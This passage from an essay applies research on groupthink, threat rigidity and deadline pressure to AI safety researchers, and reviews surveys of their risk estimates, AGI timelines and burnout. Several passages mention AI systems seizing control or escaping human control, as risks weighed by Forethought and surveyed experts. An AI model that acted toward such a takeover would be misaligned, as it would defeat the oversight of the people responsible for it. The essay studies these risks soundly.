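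Laboratory work on leadership is more consistent. In a study by Matie Flowers, four-person groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts, whether the members were friends or strangers. In a study by Carrie Leana, groups whose leaders stated a preference early tended to accept it, though members privately agreed with it less. Esser concluded that the evidence for leadership and procedure was stronger than the evidence for cohesion, and that researchers had run too few experiments on the other conditions, including threat, to say much about them.

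### Threat rigidity

Management researchers have a separate theory of threat, which does not require a group to care about its image. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that people, groups and organisations all react to threat in the same way. They consider less information from fewer sources, and a few people at the top take control. Both changes push them towards the response they have practised most. The paper supports this with a review of earlier research and no new data.

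Amabile and Conti (1999), who applied the theory to a company that was cutting jobs, give its definition of a threat as an event or circumstance in which people foresee harm to their vital interests. This definition is broad and plainly includes extinction. According to Rhee's account of the theory in *Shared Anxiety and Group Effectiveness*, a group under threat or time pressure seeks consensus so that it can act as one, its attention narrows, and it ignores information that does not fit. This would support the premise that threat and lack of time produce concurrence-seeking, even among people who still hope for a better plan.

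According to threat-rigidity theory, people under threat fall back on what they have practised. This can help, as when pilots whose engine catches fire rely on their training, and Staw et al. discussed useful consequences of rigidity as well as harmful ones. It does harm when the threat is new and the old response does not fit it. Nobody has practised preventing an AI catastrophe, but researchers have practised writing papers, training models, running evaluations and arguing on forums. If the theory holds for them, they would be expected to do more of these things as the danger seems to come closer, and to leave the choice of direction to a smaller number of senior people. A sudden turn by machine-learning researchers to street protest would not be threat rigidity, even if it were a mistake they had agreed on too quickly.

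After four decades, threat-rigidity theory is popular but underdeveloped. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature and found that researchers often cite the theory without keeping to its assumptions and core arguments. The review called for research into what sort of threat makes people rigid and under what conditions, and for better methods of following the effects over time. Anyone applying the theory to AI safety needs to know what sort of threat makes people rigid, and the literature does not yet have an answer.

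A more rigorous recent study, Asija and Ringov's *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism*, followed firms over time using a quasi-natural experiment, in which outside events expose some firms to a threat and spare others. The threat of losing knowledge made firms' research and development less dynamic, though some firms could stay adaptive. Corporate R&D is closer to a research field than a factory puzzle is, but these firms feared for their commercial advantage, which is not a safety researcher's main fear.

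### Anxious groups and crisis teams

Rhee's own proposal separates tasks that anxiety might help from tasks it might harm. She argues that people who share anxiety plan more, monitor their progress more and criticise one another's ideas more bluntly. She predicts that such a group will choose better among options it already has, but will have fewer original ideas and learn less. She presents no data, and her claim that anxious groups criticise more conflicts with Janis's claim that groups under stress suppress criticism. If she is right, anxious alignment researchers might rank existing research agendas well but struggle to invent new ones. That would be a serious loss because nobody knows whether any existing agenda will work.

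Few experiments have tested anxiety itself. Michael Callaway, Richard Marriott and Esser found in 1985 that groups of people with dominant personalities reported less anxiety than groups of less dominant people, disagreed more openly, took longer and made better decisions. Because the experiment did not manipulate anxiety, confidence alone may explain the better decisions. *Anticipatory Threat Mitigates the Breakdown of Group Cooperation*, a more recent study of 105 people by Lojowska, Gross and De Dreu, found that expecting a threat helped small groups keep cooperating. This may make it easier for them to act together, but the study does not show whether they examine their plans any less.

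Marceline Kroon, Paul 't Hart and Dirk van Kreveld simulated a crisis by asking groups to run a prison during a riot and make three decisions. When the researchers told members that they would have to answer for the outcome, individually or together, the groups found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and took fewer risks. These groups also seemed to make better decisions, although only one rater judged the quality. A later study by Kroon and others found similar effects among men but not among women.

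This seems to conflict with Turner and colleagues, since a person who must answer for a decision also fears judgement. Perhaps members who expect to justify a decision have a reason to look for its flaws, whereas the filmed students had only their image to protect. Kroon and 't Hart also distinguished groups that expect failure and avoid thinking about it from groups that are carried away by the chance of a great success. They expected accountability to help only the groups that expect failure. Groups of pessimists would be of this kind, so on this account too, gloom does not rule out groupthink.

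Crisis teams can also train against rigidity. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009), a conference paper on emergency response, recommends the habits of "high-reliability organisations", which run hazardous operations with few accidents. It also recommends crew resource management, which teaches flight crews to share information and junior members to speak up. Such training prepares people to keep listening even when they are frightened.

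### From small groups to a research field

Students who spend half an hour on a factory's problem differ from AI safety researchers in ways that could strengthen or weaken these effects. Researchers have years to change their minds, but also years to build a reputation on one idea. Strangers criticise their work in public, and there is no scoring key for their decisions. The evidence therefore supports some suspicions better than others, and it supports hardly any conclusion based on how frightened people are.

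Two safety teams that are equally afraid of AI might each review a research programme after two years. In the first team, the head opens by defending the programme, everyone in the room has worked on it, and the team has never agreed what result would count as failure. The second team wrote down what would count as failure at the start, and its head speaks last, after two outside reviewers have reported. McCauley, Tetlock and the laboratory work on leadership give reason to worry more about the first team. An outsider could check most of these differences without asking anyone how they feel.

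Turner and colleagues warn that the usual remedies, such as outside experts, devil's advocates and second-chance meetings, may make members more defensive if they increase the threat to the team's image. A funder might do better to say in advance that it expects most of the projects it funds to fail, so that a team can report failure without disgrace. This suggestion is a guess from one experiment with distracting music, and its drawback is that a team that can always blame failure on the odds is less accountable.

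McCauley separates the quick decision by Kennedy's advisers to respond militarily to the missile crisis from their careful comparison of an air strike with a blockade. An observer of that comparison would have admired their care and might have missed the earlier decision. Similarly, a safety team at an AI company may compare a dozen alignment methods thoroughly after deciding in its first week that its members should help build the systems they fear. Anyone judging the field's deliberation has to examine such early decisions separately from the careful ones that follow.

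## What deadlines do, and when stopping early is right

McCauley found that time pressure did not predict which of Janis's cases involved groupthink. Experimenters have found, more narrowly, that members of a group with a deadline turn against whoever is holding up agreement as time runs out.

### Dissenters near the deadline

The psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster trace this reaction to a need for closure, which their theoretical paper *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996) defines as a desire for definite knowledge on some issue. A person in this state wants an answer as soon as possible and then wants to keep it. Some people feel this need more than others, and circumstances can strengthen it in anyone, for instance by leaving little time or making it tiring to think.

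Kruglanski (2004), in *Group Phenomena*, describes an experiment in which groups of Scouts in Tel Aviv had to choose where to hold a two-week working camp. They could go to an established kibbutz with swimming pools and tennis courts or to a new desert settlement without indoor bathrooms. The Scouts were idealistic and overwhelmingly preferred the desert. The researchers secretly asked one moderately popular member of each group to argue either for the desert, like everyone else, or for the kibbutz. Some of these members spoke near the start of the discussion and some near the deadline. Others spoke just as late, but the researchers had postponed the deadline, so their groups had as much time left as those that heard the member early.

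Timing did not affect how the Scouts rated a member who agreed with them. Dissenters lost no standing if they spoke early and lost the most if they spoke near the deadline. Those who spoke late under a postponed deadline lost less, but still a substantial amount.

The time remaining, which Kruglanski stresses, clearly mattered, but the groups whose deadline was postponed still thought worse of the dissenter even though they had plenty of time left. Perhaps a group that has talked for a while regards its discussion as nearly finished. If so, extra time only partly restores its patience, and a field that pushed back its AGI forecasts might not reopen questions it had already answered.

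Kruglanski and Webster got a similar reaction using noise instead of a deadline. University of Maryland students who favoured drug tests for athletes discussed a case with two of the researchers' confederates, one who agreed with them and one who did not. Students in a noisy room, where thinking took more effort, rated the dissenter lower than students in a quiet one did. To check whether the noise had simply irritated people, the researchers repeated the experiment and let some groups decide by majority vote. This time the noise turned students against the dissenter only in groups that needed his consent. A safety team could copy the majority rule by letting members put an objection on record while the others go ahead.

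In another experiment Kruglanski describes, mock jurors with a high need for closure all wanted to agree with their partner, but only those without a firm opinion were easy to persuade. Those who had read a legal analysis and formed a firm opinion refused to change their minds, apparently hoping to convert the other person. If research fields work the same way, people with established positions would hold to them more firmly as the deadline seemed to approach, and newcomers would adopt those positions.

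Outsiders can see this pressure, so an observer of a research team would not have to rely on its members' word. De Grada and colleagues filmed ten groups of four who played the managers of a company's departments and negotiated how to divide a cash prize among deserving candidates, in discussions that averaged 46 minutes. Members of the five groups with a high need for closure reported more pressure to conform. Two observers who watched the tapes without knowing which groups were which also saw more pressure to conform in those five groups.

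### What hurried groups leave out

Deadlines may also affect which facts a group discusses. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each member has some facts the others lack and the group can find the best option only by pooling them. In Webster's study, each member of a three-person group got a file on candidates for a student office. Each file made candidate A look best, but together they favoured candidate C, who had six good points and two bad ones, while A had four of each.

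Webster used vodka to raise group members' need for closure, reasoning that alcohol makes thinking harder. The more members had drunk, the fewer unique facts they mentioned and the less often their group chose C. Alcohol is a crude substitute for a deadline because it has many other effects, but members' reported wish for a quick agreement seemed to account for the result. Alcohol made no difference when members expected to explain the decision to the experimenter on tape. This fits Kroon's prison-riot simulation, in which groups that had to answer for the outcome found it harder to agree.

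*Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution* (Bowman, 2002) explains a theory of time pressure that Steven Karau and Janice Kelly proposed in 1992. In their view, a hurried group attends to whatever seems most central to finishing the task and ignores the rest. This helps if the facts that seem central are the ones the group needs. Moderate pressure should therefore improve decisions and severe pressure should harm them, while a group with unlimited time may not concentrate.

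In 1999 Kelly and Karau asked groups of three to choose which of two cholesterol drugs a company should sell. Taken together, the facts favoured the second drug. The researchers told some groups to decide as quickly as possible and others to take as long as they needed, and varied the members' initial preferences.

| Members' preference before discussion | What time pressure did |
|---|---|
| The better drug | Made them more likely to choose it |
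| The worse drug, mildly | Made them less likely to discover their mistake |
| The worse drug, strongly | Seemed to help them discover their mistake |

The last result surprised Kelly and Karau and only approached statistical significance. Bowman also doubted it because even the hurried groups reported little time pressure, and because they had been asked to imagine reporting to the company's president, which may have made them more careful. In his own version of the experiment, groups under low time pressure chose the best drug more often. So did groups whose fact sheets marked which facts only one member had.

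*Group interaction and group decision-making*, an experiment with the same kind of task, found that time pressure led to worse decisions only when the members strongly agreed beforehand. In Kelly and Karau's experiment, pressure had unexpectedly seemed to help in that condition. The prediction that quality rises and then falls with pressure has not held up well either. *A comparison of the performance of structured and unstructured groups* tested three levels of time pressure on logic problems and found differences in the quality of the answers, but not that pattern.

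Despite these disagreements, *Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity*, a review of the literature, concludes that time pressure generally makes groups work faster but less well, because they explore less and rely on familiar strategies. But there are exceptions. Bowman cites a study by Sethi in which product development teams under time pressure made products as good as those of other teams. Of these tasks, product development is the closest to research.

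### The night before *Challenger*

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that cold would make the rubber rings in the rockets' joints too stiff to seal them. They did not want to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 °C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch, and forecasters expected a freezing night.

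A NASA manager asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about half an hour. One of them told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then approved the launch, although the engineers still objected. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven crew members died.

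The engineers were in much the same position as the Scout who spoke up late. NASA had postponed this launch several times, and it planned to increase its flights from nine in 1985 to 24 a year by 1990. But the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision at length, gave less weight to the schedule. She argued that NASA and Thiokol, after seeing damaged rings on earlier flights, had gradually come to accept the damage as normal. On her account, the managers might have made the same mistake even with another week to decide.

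Whichever explanation is right, waiting for a warmer day would have put NASA further behind schedule but would not have made the flight less safe. The danger came from the launch, and NASA controlled its date. AI safety researchers do not control when a company builds AGI, so if they spend a year thinking, they may have a year less to act before it happens.

### Quick decisions that work

Janis and Mann expected hypervigilance to produce bad decisions. Joan Johnston, James Driskell and Eduardo Salas questioned this in *Vigilant and Hypervigilant Decision Making* (1997). They pointed out that someone who isn't panicking can also search selectively, consider only a few alternatives and choose without a long review. People they trained to work this way did better on a simulated naval task than people they trained to search thoroughly.

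A quick method suits tasks in which information arrives fast, the possible answers are familiar and a late answer is useless. For example, when an AI system behaves dangerously during a test, the staff on duty have to decide within minutes whether to shut it down, and they should not begin by surveying their objectives. Choosing a research programme is different, because the best option may be one nobody has thought of yet. The naval experiment is a good reason not to treat every short search as a defect, but it does not show that a short search is good enough for that choice.

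### From minutes to years

Nearly all of these experiments use deadlines of minutes or hours. The Scouts knew their time was running out as the dissenter spoke. A researcher who expects AGI in three years has time to hear a colleague out this afternoon, and nobody has tested whether a deadline years away makes her less willing to do so.

A distant deadline could affect a group by producing nearer ones. NASA's plans for 1990 led to a decision that managers had to make in one night. In AI safety, someone who believes that time is short may set a date for a paper, a grant round or a policy campaign, and the group works to that date. The laboratory findings are most relevant to the meetings just before such a date.

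AGI forecasts also change, so the deadline moves. *Task context changes* describes two experiments, one in which teams' available time changed unexpectedly and one in which their workload did. The teams adjusted their pace in ways that harmed their creative work. If research teams respond the same way, frequent revisions to timelines could be harmful even when each revision is accurate. But these tasks were also short, and a team with years to work has more time to recover from a change.

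### When another year of searching is worth it

The psychological research cannot show whether a group stopped searching too soon, because that depends on what the group could have gained by searching longer and what harm the delay would have done.

Suppose a team has a Plan A with a 10% chance of success if the team starts it now. Any plan's chance of success falls in proportion to the time used before starting it. If the team has ten years and waits one, Plan A's chance falls to 9%. Instead of starting Plan A now, the team could spend a year looking for a better plan. It has a 30% chance of finding Plan B, which would have a 20% chance of success if the team could start it now. If the search fails, the team goes back to Plan A.

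Leaving aside the lost year, searching is worth 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10% = 13%. If the deadline is T years away, a fraction 1 − 1/T of the time remains after the search, so searching yields (1 − 1/T) × 13%. That exceeds 10% only if T is more than about 4.3. A team with three years gets 8.7% from searching and should start now without searching, while a team with ten years gets 11.7% and should search.

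In general, if Plan A's chance is a, Plan B's chance is b and the probability of finding Plan B in a year is p, searching is better when T is greater than 1 + a / (p × (b − a)).

| Plan A | Plan B | Chance of finding Plan B | Search if the deadline is further off than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 30% | 4.3 years |
| 2% | 20% | 30% | 1.4 years |
| 10% | 20% | 5% | 21 years |
| 1% | 2% | 30% | 4.3 years |

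If Plan A has only a 2% chance of success, a team with three years should search, because searching raises its chance of success to 4.9%. If the team has only a 5% chance of finding Plan B, it should start Plan A even with ten years left, because searching gives it only a 9.45% chance of success. A team therefore has more reason to search when it doubts its current plan, and more reason to stop when it doubts that a better one exists.

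The last row has the same threshold as the first, although both of its plans are ten times less likely to succeed. Pessimism that lowers every plan's chance of success by the same factor does not affect the choice. So an observer cannot judge from a researcher's P(doom) alone whether she should keep looking.

This makes Janis's theory hard to apply, because a group with little hope of finding a better option is often right to stop searching. The stress-driven group and the sensible group may hold the same belief but have reached it in different ways. A team that has spent two years on alternatives and watched them fail has good evidence for its low estimate of p. If a team's estimate is low because its founder said in the first week that nothing else could work, the team lacks that evidence and can hardly discover that the founder was wrong without searching.

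A team that searches for a year and finds nothing faces the same choice again with one year less. Applying the rule to the time remaining, a team that starts with ten years should be willing to search for up to six, which raises its overall chance to about 13.6%. This assumes the chance of finding Plan B stays at 30% every year. In practice, people try the most promising ideas first, and each failure is some evidence that there is nothing to find, so the team should usually stop earlier.

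The model leaves out several other things. Some plans need a minimum amount of time, so a ten-year plan is worth nothing if the deadline is five years away. Working on Plan A can also teach a team about alternatives, which reduces the downside of starting early. But the model treats a failed plan as harmless. A plan that involves helping to build powerful AI could bring the deadline closer, and the team might not be able to undo it. That makes a longer search more valuable before such a step.

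### An uncertain deadline

Nobody knows when the deadline is. Suppose the team thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in two years or in ten. If the team knew it had exactly six years, the average of the two, it would search, because searching would yield 10.8%. But a year of searching uses up half the time if the deadline is two years away and only a tenth if it is ten years away. Searching therefore yields 13% × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 9.1%, so the team should start now.

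The early date counts for more because losing a year does more damage if the deadline is early. In this example, searching is better only if the team gives the two-year deadline a probability below about a third. If it gives that deadline 35%, the team should start at once, even though it thinks it probably has ten years. An observer might mistake this haste for panic, although it follows from the calculation.

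### Dividing the effort

A single researcher may have to choose between searching for a better plan and starting on the current one, but a field can do both. Suppose that 100 researchers have three years, and that progress on a plan is proportional to the work they put into it. If all of them search for the first year, their chance of success falls from 10% to 8.7%. If five search while 95 start Plan A, and the five find nothing, they rejoin the others and Plan A's chance has fallen only to about 9.8%. If the five find Plan B, everyone switches to it with two years left, which gives a 13.3% chance. The small search therefore improves the field's overall chance of success if the five have at least a 5% chance of finding Plan B.

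A short deadline can therefore justify most of a field in stopping its search, but seldom all of it. The plan also depends on how the 95 react when the five return after a year, with two-thirds of the time remaining, and object to what the 95 are doing. The Scouts who had already talked for a while were hard on a dissenter even when they had plenty of time left, and the 95 will also have a year's work to defend.

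A field can also divide its effort badly without anyone suppressing a doubt. According to the Alignment Forum essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, this can happen even if everyone's forecast is correct. Suppose ten funders can each pay for three projects, and all correctly believe that 70% of the field's money should go to projects that would help if AGI came within ten years, and the rest to slower ones. Each funder ranks the projects and pays for the top three, which are all fast ones. The field ends up with 30 fast projects and no slow ones, although by the funders' own estimate nine should have been slow.

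The essay adds that the gap can sustain itself. People do not propose slow projects because they do not expect funding, and funders see no good slow projects to support. The author was sceptical that AGI would come soon, but the argument does not depend on that. It assumes that funders do not look at what others have funded. If they compare lists, or if one large funder dominates the field, someone can notice that the twentieth fast project is worse than the first slow one. A shortage of slow projects would therefore be weak evidence of groupthink, because funders who never conferred could produce it.

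In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, similarly recommends a portfolio of work that would hold up whether AGI arrives next year or after 2040. He thinks it could easily be more than a decade away. A portfolio is more demanding than asking each person to pick a plan that works on every timeline, because it needs some people to work on plans that will be worthless if AGI comes soon. But if everyone picked plans that work on every timeline, they could all end up doing the same moderately useful thing.

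### Whether short timelines deserve extra weight

People should divide their effort partly according to where it would do the most good. If their work would make more difference in a world where AGI comes soon, they should give that world more weight than its probability alone would justify, though there is disagreement about how much more.

An essay on the blog Multiplier argues for extra weight with the example of a prospective master's student in public policy. She would study in 2027 and 2028 and then be 40% more effective than she would have been without the degree, until 2036. If she assumes that transformative AI will arrive at the end of 2033, studying and not studying are equally good, because five years of work at 1.4 times her usual effectiveness equal seven years at her usual effectiveness.

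The author prefers to treat the important decisions about AI as spread over time. He uses estimates from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who puts 15% of those decisions before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036 and 40% later. On these figures, she loses the first 15 points by taking the degree but gains 40% of the next 45, which is 18, so studying is slightly better.

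The author then triples the weight of the years before 2029 and cuts the weight of the years after 2036 to a third, for two reasons. If AGI comes soon, fewer people will have begun working on the problem, so each one matters more. People can also target their work better, because they already know which companies, techniques and politicians are likely to be involved. With these weights, the years before 2029 make up 44% of the total, and the degree is clearly a mistake.

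The author warns that his multipliers may be totally wrong, since he adapted them from an internal survey that had asked a slightly different question. The result for the degree is more sensitive to them than his presentation suggests. The degree loses 15 points and gains 18, so any multiplier above 1.2 for the early years would reverse the answer, even if tripling is too much.

The same adjustment changes the answer in the example of the uncertain deadline. If the team puts 25% on the two-year deadline and 75% on the ten-year one, searching yields 10.4%, slightly better than starting. But if the team's work counts three times as much in the two-year case, the two cases carry equal weight, and the team should start now.

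Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which the research organisation describes as a rough note, disputes giving extra weight to short timelines. It compares worlds in which AI takes over all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each one is. Forethought accepts that the 2027 world is more neglected and carries a higher risk of AI systems seizing control from people. But with more time, people trying to prevent this would have more money, more trained researchers and a better understanding of the problem. Effective altruism, the movement that provides much of the support for AI safety, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued, its resources would be two to six times as large after eight years.

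Forethought also estimates that a future in which people keep control is worth 30–50% more if the change comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, mainly because a sudden change would make it easier for a few people to seize extreme power. If the figure is 50%, someone who could cut the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world should prioritize the 2027 world only if they could cut the risk there by more than 1.5 points.

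These figures rest on judgements that are even harder to check than the timelines. Forethought thinks the future would be worth less if the change came in 2045, mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's would have more influence by then. A reader who disagreed about China could reverse that part of the ranking.

Forethought's advice depends on what a person has to offer. It says that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should plausibly focus on short timelines, where a lack of skilled people is likely to be the main constraint. Funders should look further ahead, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups that use AI, probably have the most influence if AGI is more than ten years away. So even if short timelines deserve extra weight,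 that could justify a technical researcher planning for the next two years, but not funders and campaigners doing the same.

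## What safety researchers believe about danger, time and hope

An AI safety researcher can believe that the danger is great without believing that time is short or that no better plan exists. One might think a catastrophe is likely but distant, and another might expect AGI in two years and feel calm about it. Surveys give reasonable evidence about how much danger researchers see and how much time they expect to have, but little about whether they hope for a better plan. The surveys also show that many people in the field are under strain, but not why.

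### Estimates of danger

In autumn 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. About half of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 5%, and a minority of very high estimates raised the mean to 16.2%.

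The answer depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of an event at Harvard University, asked nearly the same question before it began, gave a mean answer of 50.5%. The wording differed slightly and more than two years had passed, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are also unlikely to be typical.

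Few surveys separate safety researchers from other AI experts. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 experts to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average scores for five of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
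| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The gaps are wide, but probably only seven safety researchers answered these questions, since all the group's averages are multiples of one-seventh. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, and only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied. He did not report anyone's P(doom), and his question about "timelines" asked when people wanted AGI built, not when they expected it. Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon".

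Experts who knew the vocabulary of AI safety were less likely to call the risks overstated. Field suggests that sceptics may not know the arguments. The correlation was weak, and it could equally arise because people who already worry about AI learn the vocabulary.

The Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs, gives a better picture of the people who lead the field. In February 2026, 59 attendees agreed to publish their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

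Those figures combine outcomes that some attendees wanted to separate. One put extinction alone below 10%. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, wrote in a discussion of the results that he put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly accepted his colleague Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two gives roughly 9%, so he could accurately give his P(doom) as 35% or 9%, depending on whether he meant takeover or extinction.

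Critics in that discussion objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared a set of ideas. One guessed that the attendees represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. People who think catastrophe very unlikely seldom make a career of preventing it, so some selection is unavoidable. The difference between 5% and 25% therefore does not show that working among safety researchers makes people more afraid.

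*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 international experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if AI development continued as usual. These figures are not estimates of P(doom), because the definition of catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion, which one very bad cyberattack might cause without killing anyone.

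Janis never said how probable a loss had to be for a group to count as threatened. Few people would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing, so by that standard even the typical AI researcher perceives an extreme threat. But they do not seem preoccupied by it. When another survey asked AI researchers what worried them most about AI, only 3% gave an answer related to existential risk, so the probability someone gives in a questionnaire is a poor guide to whether they are afraid.

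### Estimates of time

The forecasts below differ in their definitions of AGI and in who made them. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions.

| Who | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
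| Its superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Safety leaders at the 2026 summit | AI could do more than 90% of the jobs of 2025 better and more cheaply | 2033 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which its experts gave a median chance of 80%. Without that condition, their forecast would be even later.

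Forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that the AI researchers who gave 2047 for machines outperforming people gave 2116 for the full automation of labour. Language models largely drafted this RAND report, and the team checked it. Rewording the same question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. Yet the report concludes that much disagreement remains when the definition stays fixed, even among people in the same organisation with similar training and the same data. It also finds that forecasts made by different methods have moved earlier over the past five years.

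Safety leaders expect AGI much sooner than most AI researchers did in 2023. The national-security practitioners in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* also expect it early, with a median best guess of 2032. A third of them expected AI to escape human control irreversibly within ten years. Their agreement makes it less likely that safety researchers talked one another into expecting AGI in the early 2030s, though the practitioners may have read the same forecasts.

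Of the 59 summit attendees, 22% gave at least even odds of AGI by 2030, and 73% gave at least even odds by 2035. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher chance of catastrophe, but the correlation was only 0.25, so timelines explained about 6% of the variation in estimates of danger.

The best-known short forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo. He was the main author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far exceed human abilities. Asked on LessWrong that year whether the writers had really believed in such an early date, Kokotajlo said that he had, and that he now saw a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. He said it had been "really nice, psychologically" to see his timelines lengthen by about a year, after several years in which they had not.

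Another participant in the discussion objected to treating 2028 as the year by which events should have confirmed or refuted people's fears. He wrote that most people he knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. Kokotajlo is also much less certain than a single date suggests. In January 2026 he gave a 10% chance that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, would arrive by 2027, and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2195. His colleague Eli Lifland's equivalent dates were 2028 and 2165.

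This range affects whether a group has time to look for a better plan. In the earlier example of the 10% plan, the team should search only if it has more than about 4.3 years. A team in mid-2025 that was certain AGI would arrive at the end of 2028 had three and a half years, so it should have started work without searching. A team in February 2026 that was certain of the summit's median, 2033, had about seven years, and searching for a year would have raised its chance of success to about 11%. The choice is close in both cases, and real teams do not know any of these numbers. But the typical safety leader does not think it is too late to look for a better plan.

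### Companies and universities

Whether people expect AGI soon depends partly on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at the companies building the most advanced models, nine were academics, and the others came from nonprofits and the rest of industry. Twenty named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, since an AI that improved AI could speed up every other danger.

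Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to that point through steady improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need new ideas. Company staff said they discussed these scenarios regularly and their managers encouraged it. Academics had often given the scenarios little thought, and one PhD student said a person who raised them at a university risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot".

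The pressure to conform that Janis described exists in both universities and AI companies. In universities it favours doubt about AGI, because academics gain respect by criticising and have seen earlier promises about AI fail. In companies it may favour belief. Interviewees said that people who believed AGI was coming tended to leave academia for the companies, and that investors reward bold predictions. Several also said that their colleagues thought much as they did. This conflicts with RAND's account of disagreement within organisations, although people may agree that AGI is coming and still differ by ten years about when.

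The company researchers had a simpler explanation for their agreement. They had watched systems improve from the inside and remembered confident objections that turned out to be false. If they are right, they agree because they have better information. The interviews cannot settle this, but AI systems have improved greatly since the summer of 2025, so the academics' doubts about the path look weaker now than they did then. Short timelines among company staff are therefore poor evidence of groupthink.

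The study is limited as evidence about safety work. The participants were AI researchers, not specifically safety researchers, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. One author developed the categories alone, and a language model sorted many of the answers. The managers' openness is also limited, because a company can encourage its staff to discuss how dangerous its products may become without encouraging them to ask whether it should build them.

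### Hope of a better plan

None of these surveys included a question about hope in Janis's sense. The closest evidence comes from *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), which reported the views of about 125 alignment researchers, almost all of whom answered an appeal on LessWrong. AE Studio, a company that pursues neglected approaches to alignment, sponsored the survey.

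Most of the researchers did not think alignment research was on track to solve the problem, and more than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. But they also thought existing research agendas covered the plausible approaches poorly, and believing that good ideas remain untried is a reason to keep searching. Of the four imaginary researchers, these respondents resemble Ruth and Tom, who expect to find a better plan, more than Ines and Karl, who do not. AE Studio had a commercial and intellectual interest in this result, although it published the data so that others could check it.

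The researchers also guessed how the community as a whole would answer, and their guesses were too pessimistic. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. They were also more hopeful about significant progress on alignment before AGI than they believed others were. Kennedy's advisers made a similar mistake when they took one another's silence for confidence in the Bay of Pigs invasion. A safety researcher who wrongly thinks everyone else has given up on a slow line of research may never propose it, even if many colleagues would welcome it.

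People who led alignment organisations scored much higher than other respondents on optimism as a personality trait. The questions concerned their general outlook, not their hopes for alignment, so the scores do not show that they were overconfident about their plans. Still, the Bay of Pigs is a closer parallel for a hopeful leader with a favoured plan than for a despairing one, and less hopeful members may find it hard to argue with such a leader.

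This evidence is now more than two years old. At the 2026 summit, attendees disagreed about how well alignment was going and whether having AI systems do alignment research was a real strategy or only something to hope for. This suggests that they had not lost hope but did not agree on what gave them reason for it. The 272 experts from the wider AI field in the late-2025 study gave 18 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, but only five if practical safeguards were in place.

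### Strain and burnout

In 2026 Spencer Greenberg, who founded the psychology website Clearer Thinking, described a survey of psychological problems among people working on AI safety. The median respondent had experienced six problems. Of those who answered, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 60% felt like impostors, 59% reported burnout, 56% guilt and 54% anxiety or worry. Just over half said such problems had harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few appeared to have a clinical disorder.

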